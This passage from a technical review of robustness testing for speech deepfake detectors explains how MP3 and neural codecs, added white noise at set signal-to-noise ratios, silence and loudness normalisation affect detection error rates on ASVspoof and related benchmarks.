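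The encoder then stores the whole numbers in a code that uses few bits for small numbers and hardly any for long runs of zeros. If the result exceeds the bit limit, the encoder increases the step size and tries again. The table shows how small the limit gets.

| Bit rate | Bits for 36 ms of speech | Bits per frequency line |
|---|---|---|
| 256 kbps (uncompressed) | 9,216 | 16 |
| 160 kbps | 5,760 | 10 |
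| 64 kbps | 2,304 | 4 |
| 32 kbps | 1,152 | 2 |
| 16 kbps | 576 | 1 |

At 16 kbps, the header and settings take up 104 of the 576 bits, which leaves less than one bit per frequency line. An encoder can save only a few bits from easy passages for harder ones. At such rates it cannot stay within both the bit budget and the error allowance, so the damage becomes audible.

High frequencies degrade first because they are usually weak in speech, so rounding often turns them into zeros. Many encoders also filter out the top of the spectrum before encoding, with a lower cut-off at lower bit rates. For music at 128 kbps the cut-off is typically around 16 or 17 kHz, which doesn't affect speech sampled at 16 kHz because it contains nothing above 8 kHz. The filter affects such speech only at roughly 32 kbps and below, depending on the encoder and its version.

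### What compression removes and what it adds

Rounding and filtering can both erase traces of synthesis. A speech generator's last stage, the vocoder, turns a description of the sound into a waveform and can leave faint irregularities, many at high frequencies. If these are weak and next to a strong part of the voice, the encoder is likely to round them to zero.

Rounding also adds artefacts. Lines that flicker between zero and a small value leave moving holes in the spectrum. The rounding error of each line spreads over the whole 72 milliseconds of sound that the transform analyses at this sampling rate, so a faint smear of noise, called pre-echo, can come before a sharp "t" or "p". Encoders reduce pre-echo by analysing shorter stretches around sudden sounds. These artefacts appear in bona fide speech too, which may be why compression lowered its scores so much in the one-class tests.

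*A Study On Data Augmentation In Voice Anti-Spoofing* (Cohen, Rimon and colleagues, 2021) compared the LFCCs of one recording before and after MP3 compression at several bit rates. The 20 basic coefficients changed only mildly, but the 40 that measure how fast the basic ones are changing changed a great deal and differed between bit rates. This is probably because the encoder chooses new step sizes for each short block, which makes the sound fluctuate in ways that the speaker's voice did not. Although the comparison covers only one recording, it fits the strong reaction of the LFCC-based GMM, since these rates of change make up two thirds of its input.

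Some cues survive compression better than others. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, trained simple classifiers on clean ASVspoof 2019 speech and tested them on the 2021 telephone data, which contains several speech codecs but not MP3. With 36 acoustic measurements, the EER rose from 9.5% to 23.5%. With only four, all describing the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, it rose from 17.0% to 22.9%. The EER varied between codecs by 3.4 percentage points with four measurements and 13.1 with 36. Real and fake speech differed widely on the four measurements before compression, so a codec could distort them more before the two became hard to tell apart. The stability is of limited use because both classifiers ended up with about the same error. The 2021 data also contains kinds of spoof absent from the training data, so codecs did not cause all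 of the rise in error.

### Running the compression

1. Start from the 16 kHz, 16-bit, single-channel original and draw a bit rate from a list that is the same for bona fide and spoofed recordings.
2. Encode the recording with one named encoder, and note its version and settings.
3. Decode the MP3 file to a waveform, and resample it to 16 kHz if the encoder or decoder changed the rate.
4. Line the result up with the original and cut it to the same number of samples.
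5. Save it as 16-bit FLAC, as with the clean copies.

Cohen and colleagues followed much the same route with the free tool FFmpeg, using MP3 at 16, 48, 96, 128 and 160 kbps.

Their highest rate is also the highest that MP3 allows for this kind of audio. The format permits up to 320 kbps at sampling rates of 32 kHz and above (MPEG-1), but only up to 160 kbps at 16, 22.05 and 24 kHz (MPEG-2). Yet Shim and colleagues drew rates up to 256 kbps, and Wang and colleagues list a range of 45 to 256 kbps for the MP3 condition of ASVspoof 5. At 256 kbps, an MP3 file would be as large as the uncompressed 16 kHz recording.

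If the requested bit rate is not permitted, an encoding tool may stop with an error, raise the sampling rate or silently use the nearest permitted bit rate. If it silently uses 160 kbps for every higher request, drawing bit rates evenly between 16 and 256 kbps gives 40% of the recordings the same bit rate. It is safer to draw from the permitted rates and read the actual rate from the finished file.

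Raising the sampling rate before encoding is legitimate and may be closer to what a website does, but encoding at 48 kHz damages speech differently from encoding at 16 kHz, even when both files are 128 kbps. At 48 kHz, the 576 frequency lines cover 24 kHz instead of 8 kHz, so only a third of them describe the speech, and each set covers 12 milliseconds instead of 36.

Another problem is that encoding adds silence at the start. The widely used encoder LAME delays the sound by 576 samples and a standard decoder adds another 529, for a total of 1,105 samples, or 69 milliseconds at 16 kHz. The encoder also pads the last block, which makes the file longer at the end. LAME can store the length of both additions in the file, and some decoders use this information to remove them, but others ignore it.

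An extra 69 milliseconds matters because the length of the opening silence already partly separates real from fake speech in ASVspoof 2019. If a tester compresses only one class and leaves the delay in, a detector can use the added silence as a cue unrelated to compression. The tester can check for the delay by sliding the decoded waveform along the original until the two match best. The best match should be at zero shift.

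Rounding can also push the loudest peaks above the largest value a 16-bit file can hold, and saving the file then flattens them. Decoding to floating-point numbers first shows whether any peaks exceed that limit. If they do, turning the recording down before saving prevents the flattening, and its clean copy should be turned down by the same amount.

MP3 encoders can work at a constant or a variable bit rate. In variable mode, the tester sets a quality level and the encoder uses more bits for complicated sound. Bona fide and fake speech encoded with the same settings can then have different average bit rates, for example if the bona fide speech has more background noise. A constant rate avoids this difference, but it may still degrade the noisier class more. A tester who uses variable mode should report the average bit rate of each class.

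### Results on ASVspoof 2021

The deepfake task of the 2021 challenge was an early large test of social media formats. Liu and colleagues used MP3, M4A and Ogg, each at a lower and a higher variable bit rate, plus two double-compression conditions and an uncompressed one, for nine conditions in total. Among the ten best entries, the median EER for MP3 was higher at the lower bit rate. M4A and Ogg showed no such difference, and Ogg was easier for the detectors than MP3 or M4A at either rate.

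The table shows the EERs of three of the organisers' baselines, which Cohen and colleagues list, next to those of a much newer model. RawNet2 is a neural network that works on the raw waveform. Jung, Kim and Kim (2026) trained the newer model, from *Clustering-Free End-to-End Spoof Diarization with Encoder-Decoder Attractors*, three times without augmentation. Its column gives the mean and standard deviation of those runs.

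| Compression | Bit rate (kbps) | LFCC-GMM | LCNN | RawNet2 | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 17.39 | 23.19 | 26.98 | 12.18 ± 2.36 |
| MP3, lower rate | 80–120 | 39.20 | 34.21 | 27.63 | 26.87 ± 7.98 |
| MP3, higher rate | 220–260 | 17.97 | 23.88 | 27.49 | 21.37 ± 6.77 |
| M4A, lower rate | 20–32 | 20.95 | 25.22 | 26.72 | 14.58 ± 3.20 |
| M4A, higher rate | 96–112 | 21.43 | 23.85 | 27.23 | 13.72 ± 2.89 |
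| Ogg, lower rate | 80–96 | 22.16 | 19.06 | 18.80 | 14.36 ± 3.06 |
| Ogg, higher rate | 256–320 | 14.83 | 17.10 | 18.67 | 12.40 ± 2.48 |
| MP3, then M4A | 80–120, 96–112 | 39.03 | 28.35 | 18.74 | 25.98 ± 7.49 |
| Ogg, then M4A | 80–96, 96–112 | 26.65 | 18.54 | 19.10 | 14.69 ± 3.16 |

Lower-rate MP3 more than doubled the EER of the GMM and of the 2026 model but hardly affected RawNet2, which was already doing badly. A second GMM baseline, with different frequency features, had an EER of 48.86%, almost chance. Lower-rate M4A used far fewer bits but did much less harm to these detectors, so bit rate is a poor guide to the damage across codecs. The ranking of codecs also depends on the detector. Cohen and colleagues' own system, trained on MP3 and M4A files, had an EER of 14.62% without compression, 15.72% on lower-rate MP3 and 19.21%, its highest, on lower-rate M4A.

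The higher-rate MP3 condition left the GMM almost unchanged but seems to have hurt the 2026 model, whose EER of 21.4% is nine points above its uncompressed result. The standard deviation across runs is 6.8 points, however, and the 5.5-point gap between the two MP3 conditions is smaller than the standard deviation of either. Three runs are enough to show that MP3 is harder for this model than M4A or Ogg, but not to measure precisely how much the bit rate matters.

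Jung, Kim and Kim built the 2026 model to find the fake passages in partly fake recordings and to sort them by the method that made them. To judge a whole recording, it compares every 20-millisecond frame with a representation of bona fide speech and takes the lowest similarity as the score. A single frame distorted by MP3 can therefore make a genuine recording look fake, which may explain why the model is so sensitive to MP3.

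Ogg's apparent advantage may not come from the compression itself. RawNet2's EER is about 27% in the first five conditions of the table and about 19% in the last four. One of the last four applies the same lower-rate MP3 compression as the second row and then M4A, and a second round of compression should not make detection easier. The GMM and the LCNN also do better on higher-rate Ogg than on uncompressed audio. The recordings in the last four conditions were probably easier for some other reason, such as the voices or kinds of spoof they contained. The 2026 model's EER is nearly the same for higher-rate Ogg (12.4%) as for no compression (12.2%), so higher-rate Ogg compression may have little effect on that model.

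The three baselines had EERs of 17% to 27% even on uncompressed recordings, largely because much of the test speech came from collections that were not in their training data, so compression was not the main difficulty of the task.

### Results on ASVspoof 5

In ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues gave each evaluation recording one of twelve treatments. MP3 appears only in the track for standalone detectors. The other track imitates telephone use and also leaves out M4A and the neural codec EnCodec. The table lists the EERs of two systems from 2026, one for each track.

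| Condition | Bit rate (kbps) | Shared-encoder system | ARCAS 290M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.05 |
| Opus, 16 kHz | 6–30 | 3.13 | 0.14 |
| AMR, 16 kHz | 6.6–23.05 | 2.88 | 0.17 |
| Speex, 16 kHz | 5.75–34.2 | 3.19 | 0.04 |
| EnCodec | 1.5–24 | – | 0.28 |
| MP3 | 45–256 | – | 0.03 |
| M4A | 16–128 | – | 0.11 |
| MP3, then EnCodec | varied | – | 0.35 |
| Opus, 8 kHz | 4–20 | 3.49 | 0.29 |
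| AMR, 8 kHz | 4.75–12.2 | 3.32 | 0.13 |
| Speex, 8 kHz | 3.95–24.6 | 3.05 | 0.10 |
| Real devices, 8 kHz | varied | 4.48 | 0.10 |

*Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses one large pre-trained speech model both to check who is speaking and to detect spoofs. The system's EER stays between 2.88% and 3.49% on six speech codecs and reaches 4.48% on recordings sent through real devices. It varies much more across spoofing algorithms, from 0.48% to 7.74%.

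These figures don't measure performance on MP3. They also don't show that the system can handle unfamiliar codecs, because Farhadipour and colleagues applied the same seven codecs to the training recordings, with a 35% probability for each recording. The narrow range shows that a detector can learn to tolerate codecs included in its training.

ARCAS 290M is a commercial detector from Neural Defend. In Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, its developers report sending all 680,774 test recordings to the production service unchanged, without retraining the model for the test. The overall EER was 0.14%. The best entry in the original challenge had an EER of 2.59% and the AASIST baseline 29.12%, so the test set is not easy.

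ARCAS had a slightly lower EER on MP3 (0.03%) than on uncompressed speech (0.05%). If the twelve conditions are about the same size, each has about 11,600 bona fide recordings, and the difference amounts to about two of them. In practice, MP3 made no difference to this detector. Its highest EER (0.35%) was on speech that had gone through MP3 and then EnCodec.

### Why neural codecs can do more damage than MP3

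An MP3 file stores a rounded description of the original sound, so at ordinary bit rates the decoded waveform stays close to the original. A neural codec stores far less. One network turns the speech into a short series of codes from a learned list, and another generates a new waveform from those codes and has to fill in most of the fine detail. In the study by Abdullah and colleagues, BigCodec works at around 1 kbps and WavTokenizer at no more than 75 codes a second.

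Many speech generators end with the same kind of network that neural codecs use, so real speech that has passed through a codec can carry the traces that a detector associates with fakes.

Abdullah and colleagues tested seven existing detectors with seven neural codecs and with conventional compression at four bit rates. For conventional compression, they picked MP3, AAC (the codec inside most M4A files) or Opus at random for each recording, so there are no separate figures for MP3. The table gives the EERs on the ASVspoof 2019 test set, and its second column marks the detectors whose developers trained them on speech rebuilt by neural codecs and labelled as fake.

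| Detector | Codec-rebuilt speech as fakes | No codec | Conventional, 96 kbps | Conventional, 24 kbps | Conventional, 12 kbps | Neural codecs, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | no | 0.83 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 13.13 | 7.54 |
| XLS-R-SLS | no | 0.24 | 0.24 | 3.59 | 7.33 | 6.21 |
| CLAD | no | 1.11 | 1.20 | 2.27 | 4.09 | 6.94 |
| RawNet2 with RawBoost | no | 3.81 | 3.77 | 3.79 | 4.42 | 9.28 |
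| W2V2-AASIST | yes | 3.81 | 3.90 | 6.21 | 14.87 | 17.59 |
| MMS-300M | yes | 0.69 | 0.87 | 4.88 | 18.34 | 29.47 |
| XLS-R-2B | yes | 0.15 | 0.22 | 4.28 | 15.72 | 30.23 |

At 96 kbps, conventional compression hardly changed any result. Neural codecs raised every detector's EER, with by far the largest increases for two of the three detectors trained on codec-rebuilt fakes.

Abdullah and colleagues conclude that neural codecs harm all the detectors far more than conventional codecs do, but their figures support this only at ordinary bit rates. With conventional codecs at 12 kbps, the four detectors trained without codec-rebuilt fakes had an average EER of 7.2%, against 7.5% with neural codecs, and two of them did worse with the conventional codecs. The other three detectors averaged 16.3% with conventional codecs and 25.8% with neural ones. On this dataset, most of the extra damage from neural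 codecs therefore comes from the detectors' training.

The pattern is similar when we include the study's other two datasets. Averaged over all seven detectors and all three datasets, the EER was 13.6% without compression, 13.5% with conventional codecs at 48 kbps, 15.9% at 24 kbps, 25.1% at 12 kbps and 28.7% with neural codecs. These averages include detectors that already failed on some clean recordings, so the changes in EER are more informative than the error rates themselves.

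The 12 kbps results are also hard to translate into MP3 settings. At 16 kHz, MP3 allows 8 and 16 kbps but nothing in between, so the MP3 files in that group cannot have had exactly that rate. Unlike MP3, Opus is designed for speech at such low rates, so MP3 alone might well have done more damage than the mixture did.

AASIST's EER varied widely between neural codecs. It was 1.62% with DAC, which compresses speech less severely than most of the others, and 18.15% with WavTokenizer. A test with only one neural codec could therefore make the same detector look either robust or badly broken.

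Neural codecs can also cause detectors to miss spoofs. ARCAS missed 302 spoofs across all of ASVspoof 5. Of these, 169 had gone through EnCodec, 111 of them after MP3 compression. Its false rejections of bona fide speech were spread across the conditions with no dominant cause, so for this detector the neural codec mainly hid the evidence of synthesis.

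## Adding white noise at a set signal-to-noise ratio

To add white noise, the tester adds a separate random number to each audio sample, usually drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Unlike MP3 compression, this involves no encoder whose version and settings could affect the result, so the tester only has to choose the strength of the noise. The usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels (dB), which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of signal power to noise power. Power is the average of the squared sample values. At 0 dB, speech and noise have equal power, and every extra 10 dB divides the noise power by ten.

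### Working out the scaling factor

Call the speech x, the noise n and the factor that scales the noise a. The noisy recording is then

y = x + a·n

Multiplying a waveform by a multiplies its power by a², so the SNR is 10·log₁₀(Pₓ / (a²·Pₙ)), where Pₓ and Pₙ are the powers of the speech and the unscaled noise. Solving for a gives

a = √( Pₓ / (Pₙ · 10^(SNR/10)) )

The same formula is behind PyTorch's *torchaudio.functional.add_noise*, a function in a widely used audio library.

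Suppose the speech has a power of 0.01, on a scale where the largest possible sample value is 1, and the target is 10 dB. The noise power must then be 0.01 / 10^(10/10) = 0.001. If the random numbers have a power of 1, the factor that scales them is √0.001, or about 0.032. The table gives other targets for the same recording.

| Target SNR | Noise power | Scaling factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 0.01 | 0.100 |
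| 5 dB | 0.0032 | 0.056 |
| 10 dB | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| 20 dB | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 30 dB | 0.00001 | 0.003 |
| 40 dB | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

The SNR of the finished file is worth checking, because published code can get it wrong. Subtracting the clean recording from the noisy one leaves the noise, whose power can then be compared with that of the clean recording. The mixing function in NVIDIA's *How to Synthesize a Noisy Dataset*, a tutorial for speech recognition, takes the square root of a ratio of amplitudes instead of a ratio of powers. The noise falls by only half the intended number of decibels, so a requested SNR of 15 dB comes out as 7.5 dB. The error disappears at 0 dB, so a check at that setting alone would miss it.

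### Why silence makes the stated SNR wrong

The formula does not specify which part of the recording to use for Pₓ. The simplest choice is the whole file, but any silence then makes Pₓ lower than the power of the speech. If half of a file is silent and its average power is 0.01, the speech has an average power of 0.02. Noise with a power of 0.001 is then 13 dB below the speech, instead of the 10 dB the tester chose.

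In general, the SNR during speech exceeds the nominal value by 10·log₁₀(1/s), where s is the share of the file that contains speech.

| Silent share of the file | Extra SNR during speech |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 dB |
| 25% | 1.2 dB |
| 40% | 2.2 dB |
| 50% | 3.0 dB |
| 60% | 4.0 dB |

Padding causes the same error. Programs often add zeros to short recordings so that they can process several at once, and padding a two-second recording to four seconds produces the full 3 dB error. PyTorch's function counts the padding unless the user supplies the true lengths.

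An error that was the same for every recording would only shift the scale, but the share of silence can differ between the classes. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labelled each 10-millisecond frame of ASVspoof 2019 LA as speech or silence. Silence made up about 40% of the average bona fide recording and clearly less of most text-to-speech spoofs. People pause to breathe, and a recording usually starts before they speak and stops after they finish, whereas a synthesiser doesn't need to generate those gaps. Voice conversion spoofs had about as much silence as bona fide speech because they start from a real recording and keep its pauses.

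Adding noise at a nominal 10 dB to a bona fide recording that is 40% silent and a spoof that is 10% silent gives an SNR during speech of 12.2 dB for the bona fide recording and 10.5 dB for the spoof. The spoof's speech is noisier even though the tester used the same setting for both classes. The gap also depends on the dataset. In a second collection that Zhang and colleagues examined, one synthesiser left as much silence as the real speakers did and another left much less.

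It is better to keep silence in the file and leave it out of the power calculation than to trim it before adding the noise, because trimming alters the recordings a second time. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* reports that classifiers trained on untrimmed ASVspoof 2019 speech had EERs 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points higher when only the test audio was trimmed.

### Measuring the level of the speech alone

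The standard way to measure speech level is the "active speech level" defined in Recommendation P.56 of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). A revised text reached final comments in June 2026, according to the ITU's *Objective measurement of active speech level* (2026). *Measuring Speech Activity* (Kabal, 1997) explains the calculation. The program smooths the absolute sample values into an envelope that follows the loudness of the voice. It counts a moment as active if the envelope is above a threshold or was above it within the last 0.2 seconds, so that short gaps inside words still count as speech. It then divides the average power of the whole file by the fraction of time counted as active to get the active level. The threshold must be 15.9 dB below that level, so the program calculates both together.

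The correction is small for tightly cut sentences. Kabal's six examples, about two to three seconds long, were 89% to 96% active, so the correction was at most about half a decibel. The correction matters most for files with long pauses or long silences at the ends. Kabal also warns that the method fails on speech with a lot of background noise, because it assumes that the idle parts add almost nothing to the power. That could be a problem for the volunteers' recordings in ASVspoof 5.

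A simpler alternative is to run a voice activity detector, a program that labels frames as speech or non-speech, and average the power over the speech frames. *Analysis of DNN Speech Signal Enhancement for Robust Speaker Recognition* (2018) describes this approach with an added A-weighting filter, which imitates the ear's uneven sensitivity to frequency. The filter weakens low frequencies, where most of the power of speech lies, but barely changes the total power of white noise. A tester who uses it will therefore add less white noise for the same nominal SNR. Testers who report an SNR should state whether it refers to the whole file or to speech only, and whether they applied a filter.

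### What the noise covers up

The SNR is calculated over all frequencies together. White noise is spread evenly across them, but speech is much weaker at high frequencies. Suppose that 1% of a voice's power lies above 4 kHz, the upper half of the frequency range in a recording sampled at 16 kHz. Half of the noise power is also in that range. At an overall SNR of 20 dB, the SNR in the upper half is only 3 dB. At 10 dB overall, it is −7 dB, so the noise there has five times the speech power. Since many vocoder traces are at high frequencies, noise that listeners find tolerable may hide them completely.

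Added noise also makes the pauses in real and synthetic speech sound more alike. Pauses in a real recording contain room noise, breathing and small lip sounds, while a synthesiser may leave them empty, sometimes as digital silence (samples that are exactly zero). Zhang and colleagues found that the pauses of some ASVspoof 2019 spoofs lacked the faint background noise of bona fide recordings. Added noise fills the empty pauses with hiss and masks the breaths in the real ones.

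Whether this is a loss depends on which cue the detector used. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021), Müller and colleagues argue that detectors can legitimately use the content of silence, because a synthesiser is unlikely to imitate it perfectly, but not its duration. Noise mostly destroys the content, but the length of a pause is still easy to measure under mild hiss.

No definition of SNR makes the noise affect both classes equally if one has more pauses than the other. If Sahidullah and colleagues scaled their noise by whole-file power, it was slightly weaker relative to speech in the bona fide recordings. AASIST still made most of its extra errors on those recordings, possibly because of the hiss in their longer pauses.

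### Clipping and overall level

Adding noise can cause clipping, the flattening of loud peaks, which can also happen in decoded MP3 files. In the 10 dB example, the noise moves about one sample in 400 up or down by more than 0.095, so a recording that peaks at 0.95 can exceed the limit of 1.

Turning down the finished mixture prevents clipping without changing the SNR, because it reduces speech and noise by the same factor. But if the tester turns down only the files that would clip, noisy recordings become quieter than clean ones, and the class (real or fake) with the louder originals changes most. It is safer to halve the sample values of every recording, including the clean copies, before adding noise. *The INTERSPEECH 2020 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge* (2020) describes another solution, used in a competition for noise-removal programs. The organisers set each finished mixture to a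 random overall level, which also stops the level from revealing how much noise a file contains.

### A random range or a fixed grid

Some testers draw a random SNR for each recording. The *AddGaussianSNR* transform in audiomentations draws it uniformly in decibels, by default between 5 and 40 dB. It also adds noise with a default probability of 0.5, so about half of the recordings stay clean unless the tester changes that setting. Others use fixed levels, such as the 20, 10 and 5 dB used by Rubio and colleagues, and score each level separately.

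Drawing each recording's SNR at random from a range gives a single EER that depends heavily on the range's limits. If the SNR is drawn uniformly from 0 to 30 dB, the range Shim and colleagues used, about a third of the recordings have an SNR of 10 dB or less. If it is drawn from 5 to 40 dB, only about a seventh do. Two white-noise tests can therefore give very different EERs for the same detector. Testing at a series of fixed SNRs shows the level at which the detector starts to fail, which is usually what a user wants to know.

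A random range hides small SNR differences between the classes. In the earlier example, the SNR during speech was 1.8 dB higher in the bona fide recording than in the spoof. If all recordings followed that pattern, a program that only measured the SNR during speech could separate the classes perfectly at any fixed level. With a random draw from 0 to 30 dB, its EER would be about 47%, almost chance. Real recordings vary in their proportion of silence, so the cue at a fixed level would be weaker than in this example. The cue matters most when the tester adds noise to the training data, since the detector can then learn it. A random range is better for training, and a grid with the SNR measured during speech is better for a final test.

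Testers should generate new noise for each recording. If they reuse one stretch of noise, a detector that reads raw waveforms could learn to recognise it. Noise is already the strongest planted cue in the experiments described earlier.

### Which detectors withstand noise

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2016) made the first noisy ASVspoof data in *Spoofing detection under noisy conditions*, adding white noise and four recorded noises to the 2015 challenge data at signal-to-noise ratios of 20, 10 and 0 dB. They trained a combination of six classifiers on clean speech. On the kinds of spoof in its training data, its equal error rate (EER) was 0.00% for clean recordings, and with white noise it was 2.50% at 20 dB, 3.74% at 10 dB and 10.64% at 0 dB.

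Li and colleagues compared noise with many other alterations. They used WaveFake, about 196 hours of synthetic speech that six vocoders made from LJSpeech, a set of recordings of a single reader. They trained on 70% of it, validated on 10% and tested on the remaining 20%. Five of the ten detectors were designed to detect speech deepfakes, including RawGAT-ST, a predecessor of AASIST. For the other five, they added two layers to a large pre-trained audio model and fine-tuned the whole model on WaveFake. The table gives the detectors' EERs on clean audio.

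| Detector | Type | Clean EER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LCNN with LFCCs | purpose-built | 0.153 |
| ResNet on spectrograms | purpose-built | 0.076 |
| RawNet2 | purpose-built | 5.839 |
| RawGAT-ST | purpose-built | 0.115 |
| AASIST | purpose-built | 0.076 |
| CLAP | pre-trained | 0.038 |
| Whisper | pre-trained | 0.649 |
| Wave2Vec2 | pre-trained | 1.259 |
| HuBERT | pre-trained | 0.687 |
| Wave2Vec2-BERT | pre-trained | 0.038 |

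Each of these EERs corresponds to a whole number of errors out of 2,620 clips, a fifth of LJSpeech's 13,100, so 0.038% means one misclassified recording. The ResNet figure is probably a misprint, because Li and colleagues also report 99.24% accuracy for it at the same threshold, which would mean an EER of about 0.76%.

The 18 alterations were three kinds of added sound (Gaussian noise, background noise and music), eight modifications (such as changes in pitch and speed), and seven kinds of compression or quantisation. The sounds were added at SNRs from 5 to 40 dB. Noise did less harm than modifications and compression, and neural codecs were especially damaging. Wave2Vec2-BERT did best under noise, even at 5 dB, and pre-trained models had the clearest advantage when the noise was strong.

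That advantage had many exceptions. Music reduced the accuracy of CLAP and Wave2Vec2 as well as RawNet2. An echo after a tenth of a second cut Wave2Vec2's accuracy to 55.8% and HuBERT's to 82.3%, while the purpose-built AASIST and RawGAT-ST lost little. Whisper, Wave2Vec2 and HuBERT also lost a lot of accuracy when a strong filter removed the low frequencies. In a separate comparison of five versions of Whisper, from tiny to large, average accuracy rose with each increase in size, though the gains shrank.

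Li and colleagues also ran the altered recordings through Adobe Podcast Enhance, a commercial tool for cleaning up speech, before giving them to the detectors. This helped most with noise and MP3 compression. The tool would also process real speech, so anyone using it should check that it does not make clean bona fide recordings look synthetic.

### How a quality limit shapes the result

The finding that noise does little harm depends partly on how Li and colleagues limited the strength of the noise. To leave out audio so damaged that nobody would use it, they concentrated on settings that scored at least 3 on ViSQOL, a program that compares an altered recording with its clean original and predicts how listeners would rate it from 1 to 5.

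Such a limit is stricter for some alterations than for others. White noise is easy to hear, so the score falls quickly as the noise grows, and the limit excludes the levels at which detectors fail. Li and colleagues do report a substantial drop at 5 dB. MP3 at 8 kbps stayed above the limit, but most detectors lost a lot of accuracy on it. The study therefore shows that, among alterations that listeners tolerate about equally well, noise harms these detectors less than compression does. It doesn't show that a detector will work on a call from a noisy street, where the caller can't choose the sound quality.

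A quality limit is useful for stopping a test before noise makes it meaningless. The tester should set it from the average quality score at each noise level and keep or drop whole levels, because dropping individual low-scoring recordings could remove more real speech than fake, or the reverse. Results below the limit are worth reporting separately, since people also make decisions about bad recordings.

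The dataset also limits the conclusion, because all ten detectors were trained and tested on the same voice and six vocoders, a much easier task than the ASVspoof tests with unfamiliar spoofs. On such an easy task, a detector can lose many of its cues to noise before it makes errors. The vocoders worked from the LJSpeech recordings, so real and fake speech probably had similar pauses, and unequal silence would hardly be a problem. The results under noise are almost all plots, without the EERs that would show how far apart two detectors are. I would trust the broad ranking of alterations for this dataset, but not the general claim that detectors are robust to noise.

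*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports on a detector built on XLS-R, a large pre-trained model, and trained on Mandarin speech. The detector's equal error rate (EER) rose from 0.83% on clean recordings to 16.24% with environmental noise at 10 dB, so using a large pre-trained model was not enough to make it robust to noise. After training with RawBoost, which adds noise to the training recordings, the EER was 0.53% on clean recordings and 2.55% on noisy ones. The paper also gives "pooled" EERs of 8.54% without RawBoost and 1.53% with it, which are almost exactly the averages of the clean and noisy figures. An EER calculated with one threshold for all the recordings would usually differ from that average.

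### A benchmark with nine noise levels

Sen, Luqman and Chattopadhyay (2025) tested the most detailed range of signal-to-noise ratios, in *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection*. They mixed speech from the ASVspoof 2021 deepfake task with recorded noise from homes, offices, streets and transport, so their results are not for white noise. The ratios ran from 35 dB down to −5 dB in steps of 5 dB, and each test set used a single ratio. A further test set mixed the ratios at random and left 20% of the recordings clean.

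The detectors used three pre-trained speech models, WavLM, Wav2Vec2 and MMS, alone and in some pairs. Each model had a small classifier on top and processed two seconds of speech at a time. Training changed only the classifier in the "frozen" version and the whole network in the "fine-tuned" version. During training, each speech segment had a 50% chance of receiving noise at a random level from the grid.

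Sen and colleagues plot the EER at each of the nine levels but print no table of the values. They do describe how the curves behave:

| SNR | Frozen models | Effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Near clean (towards 35 dB) | Low EER | Modest gain |
| 10 to 0 dB | EER rises as the noise grows | EER lower by about 10 to 15 percentage points |
| 5 dB and below | Sharp decline, with most of the errors | Still a clear gain |

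WavLM was the most robust of the three, both frozen and fine-tuned. Comparing frozen with fine-tuned networks does not show how much of the gain came from the noise in the training data. The decibel values are hard to relate to those of other studies because neither Sen and colleagues nor Li and colleagues state whether they measured the speech level over the whole file or only during speech. The 2021 recordings had already gone through codecs, so the noise was added after compression, whereas in a phone call it comes before.

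In a second task, the models had to sort recordings into four groups: clean real, noisy real, clean fake and noisy fake. The frozen models often mistook noisy real speech for noisy fake speech. AASIST also erred in this direction on ASVspoof 2019. Sen and colleagues suggest that background noise distorts a voice in ways that resemble the traces of synthesis. Fine-tuning with the four labels reduced the confusion but did not remove it.

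## Normalising loudness

Loudness normalisation multiplies every sample of a recording by the same constant to bring it to a chosen loudness. Audio software often uses similar names for two other operations, so a tester should check which operation a tool performs.

| Operation | What it sets | Gain | Effect on the waveform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness normalisation | Average loudness, ignoring quiet passages | One constant for the file | Same shape, different size |
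| Peak normalisation | The largest sample | One constant for the file | Same shape, different size |
| Dynamic range compression | The gap between loud and quiet passages | Varies from moment to moment | Different shape |

Two recordings can have the same peak but very different loudness, because a single click or hard "p" can set the peak. For example, two files might both peak at 0.4, on a scale where the largest possible sample is 1, but measure −27 and −20 LUFS (loudness units relative to full scale). Scaling both peaks to 1.0 adds 8 dB to each file and leaves them 7 dB apart in loudness. Bringing both to −27 LUFS makes them equally loud, with peaks of 0.4 and 0.18.

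### How the standard measures loudness

The usual method is BS.1770, an ITU recommendation for broadcasters, currently published as *Algorithms to measure audio programme loudness and true-peak audio level* (2023). It is based on listening tests in which people adjusted the level of clips until they sounded as loud as a reference. A filtered average of the signal's power predicted the listeners' settings with a correlation of 0.982, and none of the ten commercial meters tested did better.

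For a recording with one channel, the calculation has six steps.

1. Apply two filters, together called K-weighting. One raises high frequencies by up to 4 dB, to imitate the acoustic effect of the listener's head, and the other weakens very low frequencies.
2. Cut the result into blocks of 400 milliseconds that overlap by 75%, so that a new block starts every 100 milliseconds. Ignore any incomplete block at the end.
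3. Average the squared samples in each block to get its power z. The block's loudness is −0.691 + 10·log₁₀(z).
4. Drop every block that is not above −70 LUFS (the absolute gate).
5. Average z over the remaining blocks, convert the average to loudness with the same formula and subtract 10. Drop every block that is not above this level (the relative gate).
6. Average z over the blocks that are left. The loudness of the recording is −0.691 + 10·log₁₀(average z).

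The constant −0.691 cancels the gain of the filters at 997 Hz. Turning a recording up by 1 dB raises its loudness by 1 LUFS.

A three-second recording has 27 blocks. Suppose 15 contain speech at −20 LUFS, six contain room noise at −45 LUFS and six contain digital silence.

| Blocks in the average | Number | Loudness |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | −22.5 LUFS |
| Above the absolute gate (−70) | 21 | −21.5 LUFS |
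| Above the relative gate (−31.5) | 15 | −20.0 LUFS |

Long pauses cause an error when a tester sets a signal-to-noise ratio from whole-file power, and the gates remove most of it. Pauses much shorter than 400 milliseconds still count towards the measurement, because they share their blocks with speech.

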